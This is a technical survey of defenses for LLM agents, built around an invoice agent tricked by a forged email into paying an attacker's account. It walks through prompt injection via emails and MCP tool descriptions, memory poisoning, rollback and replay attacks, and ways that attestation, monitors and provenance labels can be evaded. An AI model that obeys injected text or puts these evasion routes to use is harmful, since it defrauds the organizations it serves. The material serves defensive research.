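Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a much simpler check on the agent's configuration and measured how many attacks it stopped. They simulated eight organizations whose agents handle student records. When a request entered the simulation, a program compared the first agent's model, one search tool and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with approved values. The program ran this check once, in the same process as the agent, and did not sign the result. It did not check agents that the request reached later.

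| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Data contains a hidden instruction | 52% | 52% |

The swapped model did its job normally, so its behavior didn't reveal the swap. In the other cases, some attacks failed even without the check because the agent's model refused to comply. Two of the five models tested never stopped the hidden instruction, while another stopped it 93 percent of the time.

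A panel of five language models, four of which were also being tested, judged the outcomes. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, and the changes for the model and the prompt are far larger than that. The gain for the search tool is smaller, but in that test the check itself rejected every replaced tool.

The perfect scores apply only to the substitutions the researchers made. They identified the search tool by its module and function names, so altered code under the same names would presumably pass. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, run on their providers' servers and have no public weights, so the check could compare only their names.

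An attacker who controls the process running the check could also change its result, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a signature would add nothing unless a separate party produces the measurement. They have also released a software package in which the caller's organization writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. The agent's host then signs a report of what is running now, and the receiving organization compares the report with the token. A payments service outside the company could use this, but an attacker who controls the host can make it sign a false report. The success rates come from the simulation, not the package.

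In Omega, the processor signs the basic report with a key that the host's administrators do not have. The payments service still has to decide whom to trust to confirm that the key is genuine. Spina and colleagues describe several arrangements. A certificate chain can lead directly to the chip maker, the cloud provider can check the chip's report and issue its own signed token, or the chip maker can run a service that issues tokens. One machine may use different arrangements for its processor and its GPU. A company that chose a TEE because it did not trust its cloud provider's administrators should not rely on a token from that provider as proof that the TEE is genuine.

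### A common record format

A payments service that deals with agents from many companies would want their evidence in one format. TRACE (2026), short for Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposal for one. Its published example happens to describe an agent named "payments-processor". The record contains:

- the agent's SPIFFE identity;
- the model's provider, name, version and weights digest;
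- the type of TEE and its measurement;
- a hash of the policy, its version and whether the system enforced it;
- a label for the data, which is "confidential" in the example;
- a hash of the tool-call transcript and the number of calls;
- a hash of the build and the name of the tool that produced it;
- the verifier's verdict;
- the time, a public key and a link to an entry in a public log.

TRACE mostly combines existing standards. Its signed envelope is an Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format, and its attestation roles come from RFC 9334. SLSA, a standard for software supply chains, supplies the build information. SCITT, an IETF effort on transparency logs, supplies the append-only log, and EAR, a draft format for attestation results, supplies the verdict.

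According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the format came from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing vendor, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. OPAQUE and its supporters have a commercial interest in a record that depends on confidential-computing hardware. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on August 25 that it would provide neutral governance. It also cited nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but such counts normally include automated installations and do not show how many companies use the format. The announcement originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as technical host, but Infosecurity Magazine later noted that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. The June release was a developer preview, version 0.1, with a warning that later versions might be incompatible.

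After the forged March invoice, a record in this format would show the approved model, a valid TEE, an enforced policy and the correct number of tool calls. The payee would appear only in the transcript. An auditor who had kept the transcript could use the hash to confirm that it was unaltered, and would then find the payment to 9027. The example has no separate field for the system prompt, the agent's memory or the text it read, so the record would not show where the account number came from.

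The transcript's hash also comes too late to help with the payment, because it can include only calls that the agent has already made. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if the format were generally adopted, people could control what agents are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did". The format is better suited to proving what agents did. It helps control them only if the hashed policy has a rule about payees and the payments service knows which rule the hash represents.

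The weights digest in the example is for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not publish that model's weights, so a customer could not calculate the digest and would have to get it from Anthropic. The same is true of most of the strongest commercial models, so for many agents this field will depend on a statement by the model's provider.

### Measuring again while the agent runs

Most of these measurements are taken at startup, so they don't detect a later break-in. Spina and colleagues therefore add evidence that the system collects every 60 seconds by default. The system checks the kernel by hashing the table through which programs call kernel functions and comparing the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. It also records newly loaded programs, new processes and outgoing network connections, and compares them with the workload's expected behavior.

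Each round ends in a verdict of pass, alert or fail. The company can connect the verdict to SPIRE so that a server receives or renews its credential only while the verdict is a pass. A compromised server would then lose access to the payments service when its current credential expired, or sooner if the company revoked it.

This would catch many ordinary intrusions. If someone opened a command shell on the invoice agent's server, loaded a kernel module or copied supplier records to an unknown address, the next round would probably show it. A more careful intruder could use Linux's debugging features to attach code to kernel functions, which leaves the hashed table and the module list unchanged. Spina and colleagues say that a system that does not look for code attached this way must disclose the gap, and they acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the expected behavior will cause no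 violation.

An agent that follows an injected instruction fits that description, because it uses the same mailbox and payments service as usual. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation, but they propose a signed list of the sources an agent may retrieve data from, with an alert if it contacts any other. For the invoice agent, this would confirm that the email came from the company's mailbox, but the forged line arrived through that mailbox too.

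Their design puts the program that evaluates the evidence inside the TEE or next to it and sends only a signed verdict outside. This keeps private data in place and avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory every minute. But an evaluator in a neighboring container normally shares a kernel with the agent, so an intruder who takes over the kernel may be able to alter the verdict. An evaluator at a higher privilege level, like Omega's trusted monitor, is better protected.

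The framework is still a draft, and MITRE accepted comments on it until August 31, 2026. Both partner companies sell related products. Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* advertises the company's software as implementing the repeated checks. The argument for measuring more than once is sound regardless of who sells the software, but a buyer should ask how many real intrusions a product has caught and how many false alarms it has raised.

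### How a matching measurement can mislead

The simplest failure is an unmeasured component. Suppose the invoice agent loads a script from a shared folder to match suppliers' names, and nobody added the folder to the list of measured parts. An intruder can edit the script, and every report will still pass. The company may not notice until a supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. To find such gaps in advance, the company can change each part in a test environment and check whether the evidence changes.

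A second weakness is the time between the check and the payment. Bodea and colleagues measured 1.67 seconds per model request, so if the system reports every 60 seconds, an agent could make about 35 model requests between reports. The money may already be gone when the next report fails. Supplier payments are rarely urgent, so the payments service could hold each transfer until it receives a passing report produced after the transfer request. It should also treat a missing report as a failure, because otherwise an attacker could avoid a bad verdict by blocking the reports.

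Attacks on the hardware are harder to notice. Someone with physical access may tamper with the machine, and a side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Bodea and colleagues exclude both from Omega's protection. An attacker who extracted a processor's signing key could produce a false report about any software, and it would pass verification. The payments service would have to wait for the chip maker to announce the problem, then require newer firmware or stop accepting the affected processors. A thief has little reason to attempt this if he can get the money by sending an email, but a company that handles state secrets might need to plan for it.

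Omega's final report includes a hash of the input, which is the easiest of these measurements to overrate. If the user pastes the forged invoice into a request, the hash proves that exactly this text arrived. It would match equally well whether the account number in the text ended in 4410 or 9027, so it doesn't show that the invoice is genuine. In the company's actual setup, the hash would cover only the user's request, such as "Pay today's invoices". The email arrives later as the result of a tool call and would appear, at most, in Omega's activity log. A hash of the email would still let an investigator show that the text the agent received included the line about the new bank, provided someone had kept a copy of the email.

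## Verifying that memory and tool descriptions are current

A system prompt can keep the same hash for months, but the invoice agent's supplier records change whenever a supplier changes banks, so nobody can supply their hash in advance. The company can record a new hash after the agent finishes each task and check the stored records against it before the next one begins. This would establish state continuity, the guarantee that a system resumes only from the latest state it was authorized to reach. It works only if the company keeps the hash where an intruder cannot replace it along with the records.

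### Why a signature cannot prove freshness

Suppose the company's software signs the supplier records after every change. Last year's signed copy lists the paper merchant's old account, ending in 2208, and this year's lists the new one, ending in 4410. An intruder who controls the storage replaces this year's copy with last year's, including its signature. The signature still verifies because the company did sign those records. A date inside the file doesn't help, since the agent cannot tell from an old date that a newer copy existed.

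*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), a proposal for verifying changes to an agent's state, notes that a signed snapshot does not by itself show that the state is current. Linking the signatures into a chain does not fix this, because an intruder can remove the most recent ones. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) acknowledges that someone with access to the storage could roll its signed ledger back to an earlier valid point, so the framework makes a restarted machine rejoin its group as a new member.

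A running program can detect that a file has been replaced with an older version by keeping the latest hash in its own protected memory, but a restart erases that hash. According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), a program that recovers after a rollback cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash. The paper's example is a TEE that limits password guesses and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can get unlimited guesses by repeatedly crashing the TEE and restoring the disk to its state before the last guess.

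The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that cannot be decreased. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes the standard procedure. The software hashes the whole state and signs the hash together with the counter's current value. When it later reads the state, it checks that the signed value matches the counter's current value. If last year's supplier records carry the value 1 and the counter is at 2, the software rejects them.

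Hardware counters have practical problems. *CRISP* (2024) calls Intel's SGX counters impractical because of their speed and usage limits, and says the counters in Trusted Platform Modules, a common type of security chip, are slow and wear out quickly. Each counter is tied to one machine, so the company could not move the agent to another server. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) adds that a server may crash after it increments the counter but before it saves the matching state, and the resulting mismatch looks exactly like a rollback.

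Later systems spread the job over several machines. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes Nimble, which keeps named chains of hashes on a group of TEEs, requires a majority of them to agree, and lets an operator change the group's membership. An intruder on the agent's server can restore an older version of any file there, but the group still holds the latest hash.

### The state that ElephantAgent protects

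Jin and colleagues built the ElephantAgent protocol on Nimble, published it in July 2026, and have since revised it. It protects a state C = (T, M). T contains the tools' names, descriptions, input and output formats, and permissions. M, the memory, has three parts: long-term instructions such as the system prompt, the transcript of requests and responses, and documents the agent maintains, such as reports and schedules. The invoice agent's supplier records fit best among the documents.

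C includes only the components of the full context that the agent will use as stable input in later work and that software can encode deterministically. It excludes the details of a network connection, for example, because the model never plans with them.

Two files can hold the same record with the fields in a different order, and their hashes would differ. The software must therefore write the state in one fixed form C, called a deterministic or canonical encoding, before it computes the digest h = H(C), where H is a cryptographic hash function.

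A program called the Context Guard runs in a TEE with the agent's software. On other machines, a group of TEEs keeps the ledger, an append-only list of numbered digests. The ledger stores no supplier records, only their hashes. For each request from a user, the protocol works as follows:

1. The guard fetches the tool descriptions and the memory, and computes their digest.
2. It sends the ledger a nonce. The ledger returns the number and digest of its latest entry, signed together with the nonce.
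3. The guard checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the entry with its own number and digest. After any mismatch, it aborts the request before the model receives the state.
4. The model makes a plan, and the agent's software carries out the tool calls.
5. The guard works out the next state without yet writing it, and saves an encrypted record of the pending update.
6. It submits the new digest to the ledger, which accepts it only if its number is exactly one higher than the last.
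7. Once the guard has a signed receipt, it writes the new state to storage and adds the receipt to a local history.

Jin and colleagues call this order "commit-before-finalize". If the guard wrote to storage first, a crash could leave a state there that the ledger had never recorded, and the next check would treat it as tampering. With commit-before-finalize, a restarted guard finds the pending record, checks whether the ledger has advanced and finishes the update if it has, so the crash isn't mistaken for a rollback.

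The pending record holds the actions and their results, so the guard doesn't have to rerun the model. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* describes an older system, Memoir, that recovers by replaying requests to a deterministic program. Replay would be unreliable here because a language model may answer the same request differently the second time.

If an intruder starts a second copy of the agent from the same saved state, both copies can pass the check and begin work. The ledger accepts only one entry with each number, so the slower copy fails at its next check, but it may already have made a payment by then.

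A change made outside the workflow needs an approval that specifies the component and its old and new content. The user approves the edit after it is made, so the stored state no longer matches the ledger. At the next request, the guard restores the old content in its working copy, verifies that copy against the ledger, and then commits the new content together with the results of the request. Nobody can reuse an old approval after a later change, because the old content it specifies would no longer match.

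### Three ledger entries for the invoice agent

Leaving out the initial state and the many entries in between, the invoice agent's ledger might look like this:

| Entry | What happened | Merchant's account in memory | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent recorded the merchant's original account | ends in 2208 | h₁ |
| 2 | The finance department confirmed a new account, and the agent recorded it | ends in 4410 | h₂ |
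| 3 | The agent processed the forged March invoice | ends in 9027 | h₃ |

Suppose an intruder restores the memory from entry 1 while the ledger is at entry 2. The old memory has a valid signature, but the guard computes h₁ and the ledger returns h₂, so the guard aborts the request. The intruder might also restore the guard's local history so that the guard expects entry 1, but then the entry number doesn't match either. Replaying the ledger's old reply would fail because it contains the wrong nonce. Cutting the connection to the ledger would stop the agent.

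With the forged invoice, the guard checks the memory, finds h₂ and lets the request proceed. The model reads the email and follows the added line. The agent's software writes 9027 into the merchant's record, the guard computes h₃, and the ledger accepts it as entry 3. When the clean April invoice arrives, the stored state matches h₃ and the agent pays the thief again.

From then on, the check protects the false record. If a clerk discovers the fraud and changes the account back to 4410 directly in the database, the guard will not run until somebody approves the edit. *Beyond Memory* (2026) similarly defines continuity for agents as an unbroken line of authorized states, and it concedes that cryptographic commitments cannot make an inferred memory true.

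The latest state can contain outdated records even without an attacker. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines memory systems that deliberately keep records after marking them as revoked, and still return them in response to queries. If the invoice agent's database kept and retrieved the revoked 2208 record, the continuity check would pass, because the record is part of the latest authorized state. The retrieval software has to filter it out.

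### The guarantee and its assumptions

Jin and colleagues prove by induction that every state the guard releases has the same entry number and digest as the state of the ideal copy described earlier. Both agents start from the same approved state. If their digests match after t requests, their states are the same, because nobody can find two different states with one digest. Given the same next request, model outputs and tool results, both agents then reach the same next state. The proof depends on five assumptions:

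- The ledger keeps one order of entries without gaps, and a read always returns the latest entry.
- Nobody can forge the ledger's signatures.
- Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
- The guard runs correctly inside its TEE, and nothing can bypass it.
- The guard communicates with the genuine ledger over a protected channel.

The first assumption relies on Nimble, and the paper does not re-prove Nimble's correctness. The fourth will take the company the most work. If a maintenance script can start the agent's loop without the guard, the proof doesn't cover that run. The secret keys also need protection. The team loaded them locally in its experiments but recommends that a production system release them only to programs that have passed attestation.

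The first version of the prototype accepted whatever state it found when it first started as the reference value, C₀. If the merchant's record had already contained the false account, 9027, that account would have become part of C₀. The finance department should therefore confirm the supplier accounts before the first run.

### Changed tool descriptions

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that servers use to list their tools and accept calls to them. The model chooses a tool by reading its description, so a hostile description can work as a prompt injection. In a "rug pull", the provider offers a harmless tool and changes it after the customer approves it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to the protocol, notes that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

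ElephantAgent includes the descriptions in C, so it detects this change the same way it detects a rollback. Suppose the provider of the purchase-order tool adds an instruction for the agent to first copy all supplier records into its search query. The guard fetches the new description, computes a digest that differs from the ledger's, and aborts.

The same catalog lists rug pulls that leave the tool's description unchanged. A provider can alter the tool's code, replace one of the libraries it uses or redirect calls to another server. These changes would alter the digest only if the encoded state included the item that changed.

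One response is to test what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) sends prepared requests to each tool when the customer admits the tool, then repeats them later and compares the answers. Over 16 tasks with a rug pull, this check reduced corrupted calls from 93 to 20, or from 6.3 to 1.7 percent. But legitimate tools, such as weather tools, also change their answers, so the check has to tolerate some variation. In one comparison, it refused only three of seven registry-side changes. For three of the four it accepted, it had recorded just one probe, too few to set a useful tolerance.

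The provider can also run the tool in a TEE and attest its code. In their first version, Jin and colleagues tested three small workflows and found that tool calls took 12 to 22 percent longer and startup time rose from 219 to 332 milliseconds. This slowdown may be acceptable for a payment tool, but attestation would not stop an approved tool from returning a hostile email.

Legitimate updates will also fail the check, and somebody has to approve each one. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of entries changed, but only 3.3 percent had a changed description. The most active 5 percent of servers accounted for 61 percent of all changes. At these rates, a company with 20 tool servers would see about two changed entries a month, and at least one changed description in about half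 of all months.

This is only a rough guide, because the registry's description is a summary of at most 100 characters, while the descriptions that the model reads come from the servers themselves and may change more or less often. Bharti still recommends the same basic control, which is to review a description whenever its hash changes. Reviewing the servers with the most past changes works much less well. When 5 percent of servers could be rechecked, that method found only about 20 percent of the previously known servers whose descriptions had changed.

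### Tests against other defenses

For the revised paper, Jin and colleagues added ElephantAgent to DeepSeek Harness, software for running agents from the AI company DeepSeek. They used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ran ten trials of each attack, and tested five existing defenses for comparison:

| Attack | Existing defenses that leaked the targeted content | ElephantAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tool description | 3 of 5 | withstood every attempt |
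| Rollback | 5 of 5 | withstood every attempt |

The existing defenses did badly in the comparison because such systems typically check only what enters the context. For example, a program that screens emails on arrival doesn't run when somebody swaps a file in storage. A company with one of these defenses therefore still needs a continuity check. The comparison doesn't show that ElephantAgent is the better defense overall, because the attacks were of the kind it was designed to stop.

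The team also attacked the mechanism itself 140 times, and ElephantAgent withstood every attack. The paper's catalog of such attacks includes forged or replayed messages from the ledger, a server that impersonates the ledger, interrupted updates and altered local histories. Under the proof's assumptions, a correct implementation must reject these attacks, so the trials mainly test the prototype's code. They do not test whether the assumptions would hold in a company's own installation.

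On five normal coding tasks, the agent completed all the work and took 2% to 7% longer than the unprotected version, after the team removed variations in the model's speed. In the first prototype, which ran on a different model, verification took about 4 milliseconds per request and the update about 5, which would add about two seconds a day at 200 requests. Startup took 1.8 seconds instead of 0.2. All the machines were in one data-center region, so a company with a more distant ledger should expect longer delays.

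The malicious software notice described earlier reached the agent as an ordinary tool result and passed every continuity check. The hashes proved that the history was complete and in order, but a language model acting as an auditor had to judge which step was malicious. ElephantAgent recovered in all ten trials, but only after the auditor had found the step where the notice entered.

Ten successes in ten trials are weak evidence that an auditor of this kind is reliable. A method that works only three times in four would succeed in all ten trials about 6 percent of the time. Another reason for caution is that a detection prompt tested by Dong and colleagues missed all 135 attacks on a shopping agent. The search may be simpler for the invoice agent, because once the merchant complains that a payment never arrived, ordinary software can look for the first saved state that contains 9027.

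### Returning to an earlier state

To recover from a malicious step, ElephantAgent's guard retrieves a snapshot, a saved copy of the state from before that step. It checks the ledger's receipt for that step and confirms that the snapshot has the recorded digest. It then closes the old ledger with a final marker that no agent state can match, and starts a new ledger from the restored state. An intruder who kept a copy of the poisoned state cannot resume it later, because the guard would compare it with the final marker.

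The snapshots have to survive the attack. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary backups with backups in protected storage. Both could repair simple corruption, but only the protected backups survived an attack that also destroyed the agent's own copies. The protected backups restored the agent after all eight attacks tested. ElephantAgent encrypts its snapshots on the local machine, which prevents undetected changes but doesn't stop the host from deleting them. The company should keep copies where neither the agent nor the server's administrators can erase them.

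Recovery also discards good work. In the same study, every successful restore removed the one legitimate update made after the backup. The loss depends on how often the company takes snapshots. Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day as separate requests, the company takes a snapshot each night, and the forged invoice is Tuesday's 150th. Going back to Monday night discards the 149 good steps before the attack, as well as everything after it. A snapshot after every request would save those 149 steps. If each snapshot takes up 5 megabytes, the company would need a gigabyte of storage a day.

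A company may prefer to remove only the false record and keep the rest, but this is hard to automate. *MemSecBench* (2026), which tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model, found that selective repair failed mainly because it did not preserve the harmless memories. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test with 30 malicious entries. The test's score is the harmonic mean of the share of malicious entries removed and the share of useful memory kept, multiplied by the resistance to the malicious entries' return. Doing nothing and erasing everything therefore both score zero.

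Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036. Provenance records were the most effective aid, though this result favors the paper's own format, which includes them. Every automatic method that left the rest of the memory in place failed when a malicious instruction was part of an otherwise legitimate memory. This could happen to the invoice agent if one email from the merchant's hijacked mailbox contained both a correct new postal address and a false account number. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

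### Payments that a restore cannot undo

Restoring the agent's memory does not reverse its payments, and it can lead the agent to pay twice because the restored memory has no record of recent payments. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B. The bank refused a second transfer with the same reference number, but after a restore the model generated a new number, so the bank treated the repeated transfer as new. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did.

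An attacker can deliberately make an agent restore an earlier saved state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this attack on an invoice workflow in LangGraph, a popular agent framework. The framework saved the state after the user approved a payment, but did not save it again until the agent had both paid and checked the receipt. The attacker controlled the server that supplied the receipt. By making the receipt check fail after the payment, the attacker could send the agent back to the saved approval and get a second payment without altering any saved state.

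ElephantAgent appears to have the same vulnerability. Its published procedure runs the tool calls before the guard saves the pending update. If the server crashes between the payment and that save, storage and ledger both still hold h₂. The restarted agent then passes the continuity check and may pay the invoice again.

The payments service is better placed to prevent this. It could require each payment to carry a reference that ordinary software builds from the supplier's identity and the invoice number, and refuse a second payment with the same reference. The reference would be the same after every restore because the model has no part in creating it. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general solution in which a language model compares each repeated call with a log of earlier ones, but they have not implemented it.

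Single-use approvals need a similar record. In the same experiments, a restored agent could reuse a spent approval when the service checked only the approval's signature, but not when the service kept a list of used approvals. Like the ledger, the list works because it is outside the state that somebody can restore.

### Choosing what to protect and when to stop

Protecting more of the agent's state makes it possible to detect more tampering but also requires more approvals. The supplier records and tool descriptions clearly belong in the protected state. The list of unfinished tasks does too, since *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, describes "stale commitments" as a typical failure of such lists. The purchase-order database is less suitable because other staff change it all day, and every change would stop the agent until somebody approved it.

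An intruder could still tamper with files outside the protected state, such as the cached advisory described earlier. If a company saves incoming invoices in a folder, for example, an intruder could edit one before the agent reads it. To detect such edits, the mail software could store each invoice's hash in the protected state on arrival, and the agent's software could compare the file with that hash before the model reads it. This check would not detect an invoice that was forged before it arrived.

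How often the guard verifies the memory depends on what counts as a request. If the finance department sends one request each morning, "Pay today's invoices", the guard verifies the memory once and the agent then pays 200 invoices. The company's software should submit each invoice as a separate request, so that the guard verifies the memory before each payment.

ElephantAgent stops whenever it cannot complete a check. If the ledger loses a majority of its nodes, no request can proceed until an operator repairs it. The first prototype ran three of its five ledger nodes on one machine and two on another, so the failure of the machine with three nodes would have stopped the agent. Spreading the five nodes over three machines, with no more than two on each, would let the ledger survive the loss of any one machine.

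Stopping also lets an intruder halt all payments by changing a single character in a protected file. For supplier invoices this is acceptable, since a late payment costs much less than a stolen one. The staff will see an aborted request, but they can't tell from a single digest which component changed or why. If the guard also kept a separate hash of each component, the staff could see at once whether to call the tool's provider or look for an intruder in the supplier database.

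## Tracing and screening what enters the context

A continuity check accepts the forged March invoice because the email reached the agent by the normal route. To stop the payment to 9027, the agent's software must trace the number to an email and apply a rule that emails may not change bank details. Provenance labels make this possible by recording where each piece of text came from and whether anyone with authority over the agent endorses it.

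### Labeling text and limiting its use

For the invoice agent, the procedure would work like this:

1. The program that fetches an email records the mailbox, the sender's address, the time and a hash of the text. It also records whether the email comes from the agent's principal. A supplier's email does not, because the agent acts for the company.
2. When the agent writes a summary or a memory, the software gives the new text the labels of the items the model read while writing it.
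3. Before a tool call runs, the software looks up the labels of the text behind each argument and applies the company's rules.

Ordinary software has to do the labeling. If the model filled in the labels, a forged email could include instructions on what to write.

The agent needs emails to do its job, so the rules should apply to individual values instead of whole tool calls:

| Value | Sources that may supply it |
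|---|---|
| Payee's account | the finance department's list of confirmed accounts |
| Amount | the invoice, if it matches the purchase order |
| Payment reference | the invoice |
| Supplier's postal address | email from the supplier's registered address |

Under these rules, the March email can still supply an invoice number and an amount, but not an account.

### Authenticated context

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes "authenticated context", a tamper-evident record of an agent's conversation history and intermediate results. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the design extends that company's platform.

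Every context belongs to one principal, which in this design is a user or an agent, and the software rejects updates from anyone else. Each tool call increases a sequence number. A request with an old number fails, so an attacker can't replay it. After each call, the software also extends a chain of hashes:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ s ‖ result)

Here Hₙ is the previous hash, s is the signature on the request, and ‖ denotes concatenation. If someone inserts a sentence into the history without a signed request, the recomputed hashes no longer match.

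Signed prompts carry a policy that lists allowed resources, denied resources and other constraints. When the agent derives a new step from an earlier one, the new step's policy allows only what the earlier step, the tool and the organization all allow, and prohibits anything that any of them prohibits. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that a later step therefore never gains a permission that an earlier step lacked. A policy can also require proof, such as a signed approval, that another step is complete.

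In their threat model, the attacker has complete control over outside documents. They report that the system detected 100 percent of attacks in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8 percent overhead. But they give one representative attack per category and do not state how many attacks or harmless requests they ran, so the 100 percent could be based on very few cases.

The design also gives less protection against hostile documents than the threat model suggests. Like ElephantAgent's ledger, the hash chain accepts the forged line in the March email because the line arrives in an authorized tool result. If the model then generates a request to change the merchant's record, the agent signs it with its own key, and the signature is valid even though the request originated with a thief. The hash chain does catch the paper's example of context poisoning, a false statement that the user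 is an administrator, but that statement is inserted directly into the history, which is out-of-band tampering.

In the paper's examples of injected requests for credentials, the list of denied resources would block the request even if every signature were valid. The invoice agent would get similar protection only from a rule about payees. The company could use the approval mechanism to require a signed confirmation from the finance department before any account number changes.

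Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their mechanisms do not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They add an optional check that scores how far a step has drifted from the user's original request. The check is unlikely to help here, because paying the merchant matches the request "Pay today's invoices".

### Signatures and summaries

A signature proves that someone with a particular key signed a particular text. Many mail servers sign outgoing email, so even the March email could carry a valid signature from the merchant's server.

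Summaries make signatures even less informative. If the agent condenses 40 supplier emails into a page of notes and signs it, the signature identifies the agent, which the company trusts. The notes list 9027 next to another supplier's new postal address, and nothing connects either item to its source email. Habler warned about this "trust laundering".

Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested such a case with their own system, MemLineage. In one session, an agent summarized an outside vendor's document and stored the summary. In the next, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email based on it. A system that checked only signatures rated the summary as trusted and allowed the email. MemLineage had kept a link from the summary to the document and blocked the email.

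### How MemLineage traces a memory

Each MemLineage entry identifies its writer and includes hashes of its source and of the context at the time of writing. It also has a risk level and a list of parents, which are the items in the model's context when it wrote the entry. The writer signs all of this, so an intruder who relabels an entry as trusted invalidates the signature. An append-only log records every entry, and a deletion leaves a marker.

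The risk levels are 0 for trusted text such as the user's request, 1 for text derived from trusted sources, 2 for text derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external text such as email. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced the new entry. A new entry c takes the highest level among the parents p whose weight w exceeds a threshold τ:

r(c) = max { r(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

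For example, if an email at level 3 has a weight of 0.9 and τ is 0.3, a summary of it also gets level 3. Ouyang and Hou prove by induction that an untrusted level persists through any number of summaries, as long as every weight along the way exceeds τ.

The guarantee therefore depends on the weights. The simplest method gives everything in the context a weight of 1. Another uses a second language model to score each parent's influence. A third, which has not yet been tested, reads the attention values inside the agent's own model, so it works only with open-weight models.

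When the agent requests a sensitive action, such as a transfer, a gate outside the model checks the levels of the retrieved entries that match the call's arguments. It also applies rules about which sources may supply each argument. It can then:

- allow the call;
- refuse it;
- ask the user;
- remove the untrusted text and let the model try again;
- replace the argument with a value from a trusted source.

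With the last option, the gate would change 9027 back to 4410 and pay the invoice. This is the right outcome if the email was forged, but if the merchant has changed banks, the money goes to its old account. Holding the payment until someone has called the merchant is safer.

### Tests of MemLineage

Most of the evidence comes from scripted simulations that always give the same result. MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks, while signatures alone stopped only the one in which an unregistered writer signed the entry. These results confirm that the rules work as designed, but they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

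The researchers also repeated the vendor-document test with live models. Without a defense, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model sent it. The samples are small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals allow failure rates of up to 16 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

Another test used six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Without a defense, an ordinary attack succeeded on only one task, so Ouyang and Hou configured the agent to trust instructions in tool results. The attack then succeeded on all six tasks without a defense and on none with MemLineage. The agent completed only two of its six original tasks when the bad transfers were refused, and four when the bad values were replaced.

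The researchers took the correct payee and amount for the replacements from the benchmark's answer data. A company has no such data, so it needs its own trusted source, such as the finance department's list of confirmed accounts.

Writing an entry took only about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.08, excluding the time taken by any second model that scores the parents.

### How labels get lost

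MemLineage treats an entry with no recorded parents as trusted by default. If a nightly script summarizes the mailbox and saves the summary without listing the emails as parents, the summary looks as reliable as an instruction from the finance department. MemLineage also trusts an entry if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold τ. Ouyang and Hou showed that an external source with a weight of 0.2 loses its label when τ is 0.3.

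Repeated summaries can also remove the label. In one simulation, the weight was 0.9 at the first summary and fell by 30 percent at each later one, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the label lasted through four summaries and disappeared at the fifth. The simulation used hand-picked weights, so the point at which a real scoring model would lose the label is unknown.

Stricter settings, which lowered τ and refused sensitive actions based on entries without parents, closed the gaps in the simulations. But they also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which the user had stored a direct instruction to send an email.

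Giving every item in the context a weight of 1 avoids weak links, but it also makes almost everything the invoice agent writes count as untrusted, because the agent reads an email for every invoice. A gate that blocked every sensitive action with untrusted text in the context would block every supplier payment. Such a gate stopped all 13 simulated tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted text from finishing. Rules for individual arguments let nine of them finish and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

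Labels can also disappear outside the agent. If a clerk reads the forged email and types 9027 into the supplier database, the source of the new record is the finance department. The company may lose labels, too, when it moves the agent's memories to another system. *MemMark* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark for cases like this, in which a copy of the memory may arrive without its logs or trusted metadata.

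The best precaution for bank details is to keep them out of summaries. Ordinary software can copy an account number into a separate field with a link to the original email, so no model has to keep track of where the number came from.

### Warnings and enforced limits

A simpler approach is to warn the model about a text's source and rely on it to be careful. Shub Argha of Arcade.dev tested a warning that stored context had come from another agent. The warning reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8 to 33.3 percent, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*. The foundation, an industry group, calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". Its article does not name the model or give the number of trials, so the figures may not apply to other agents.

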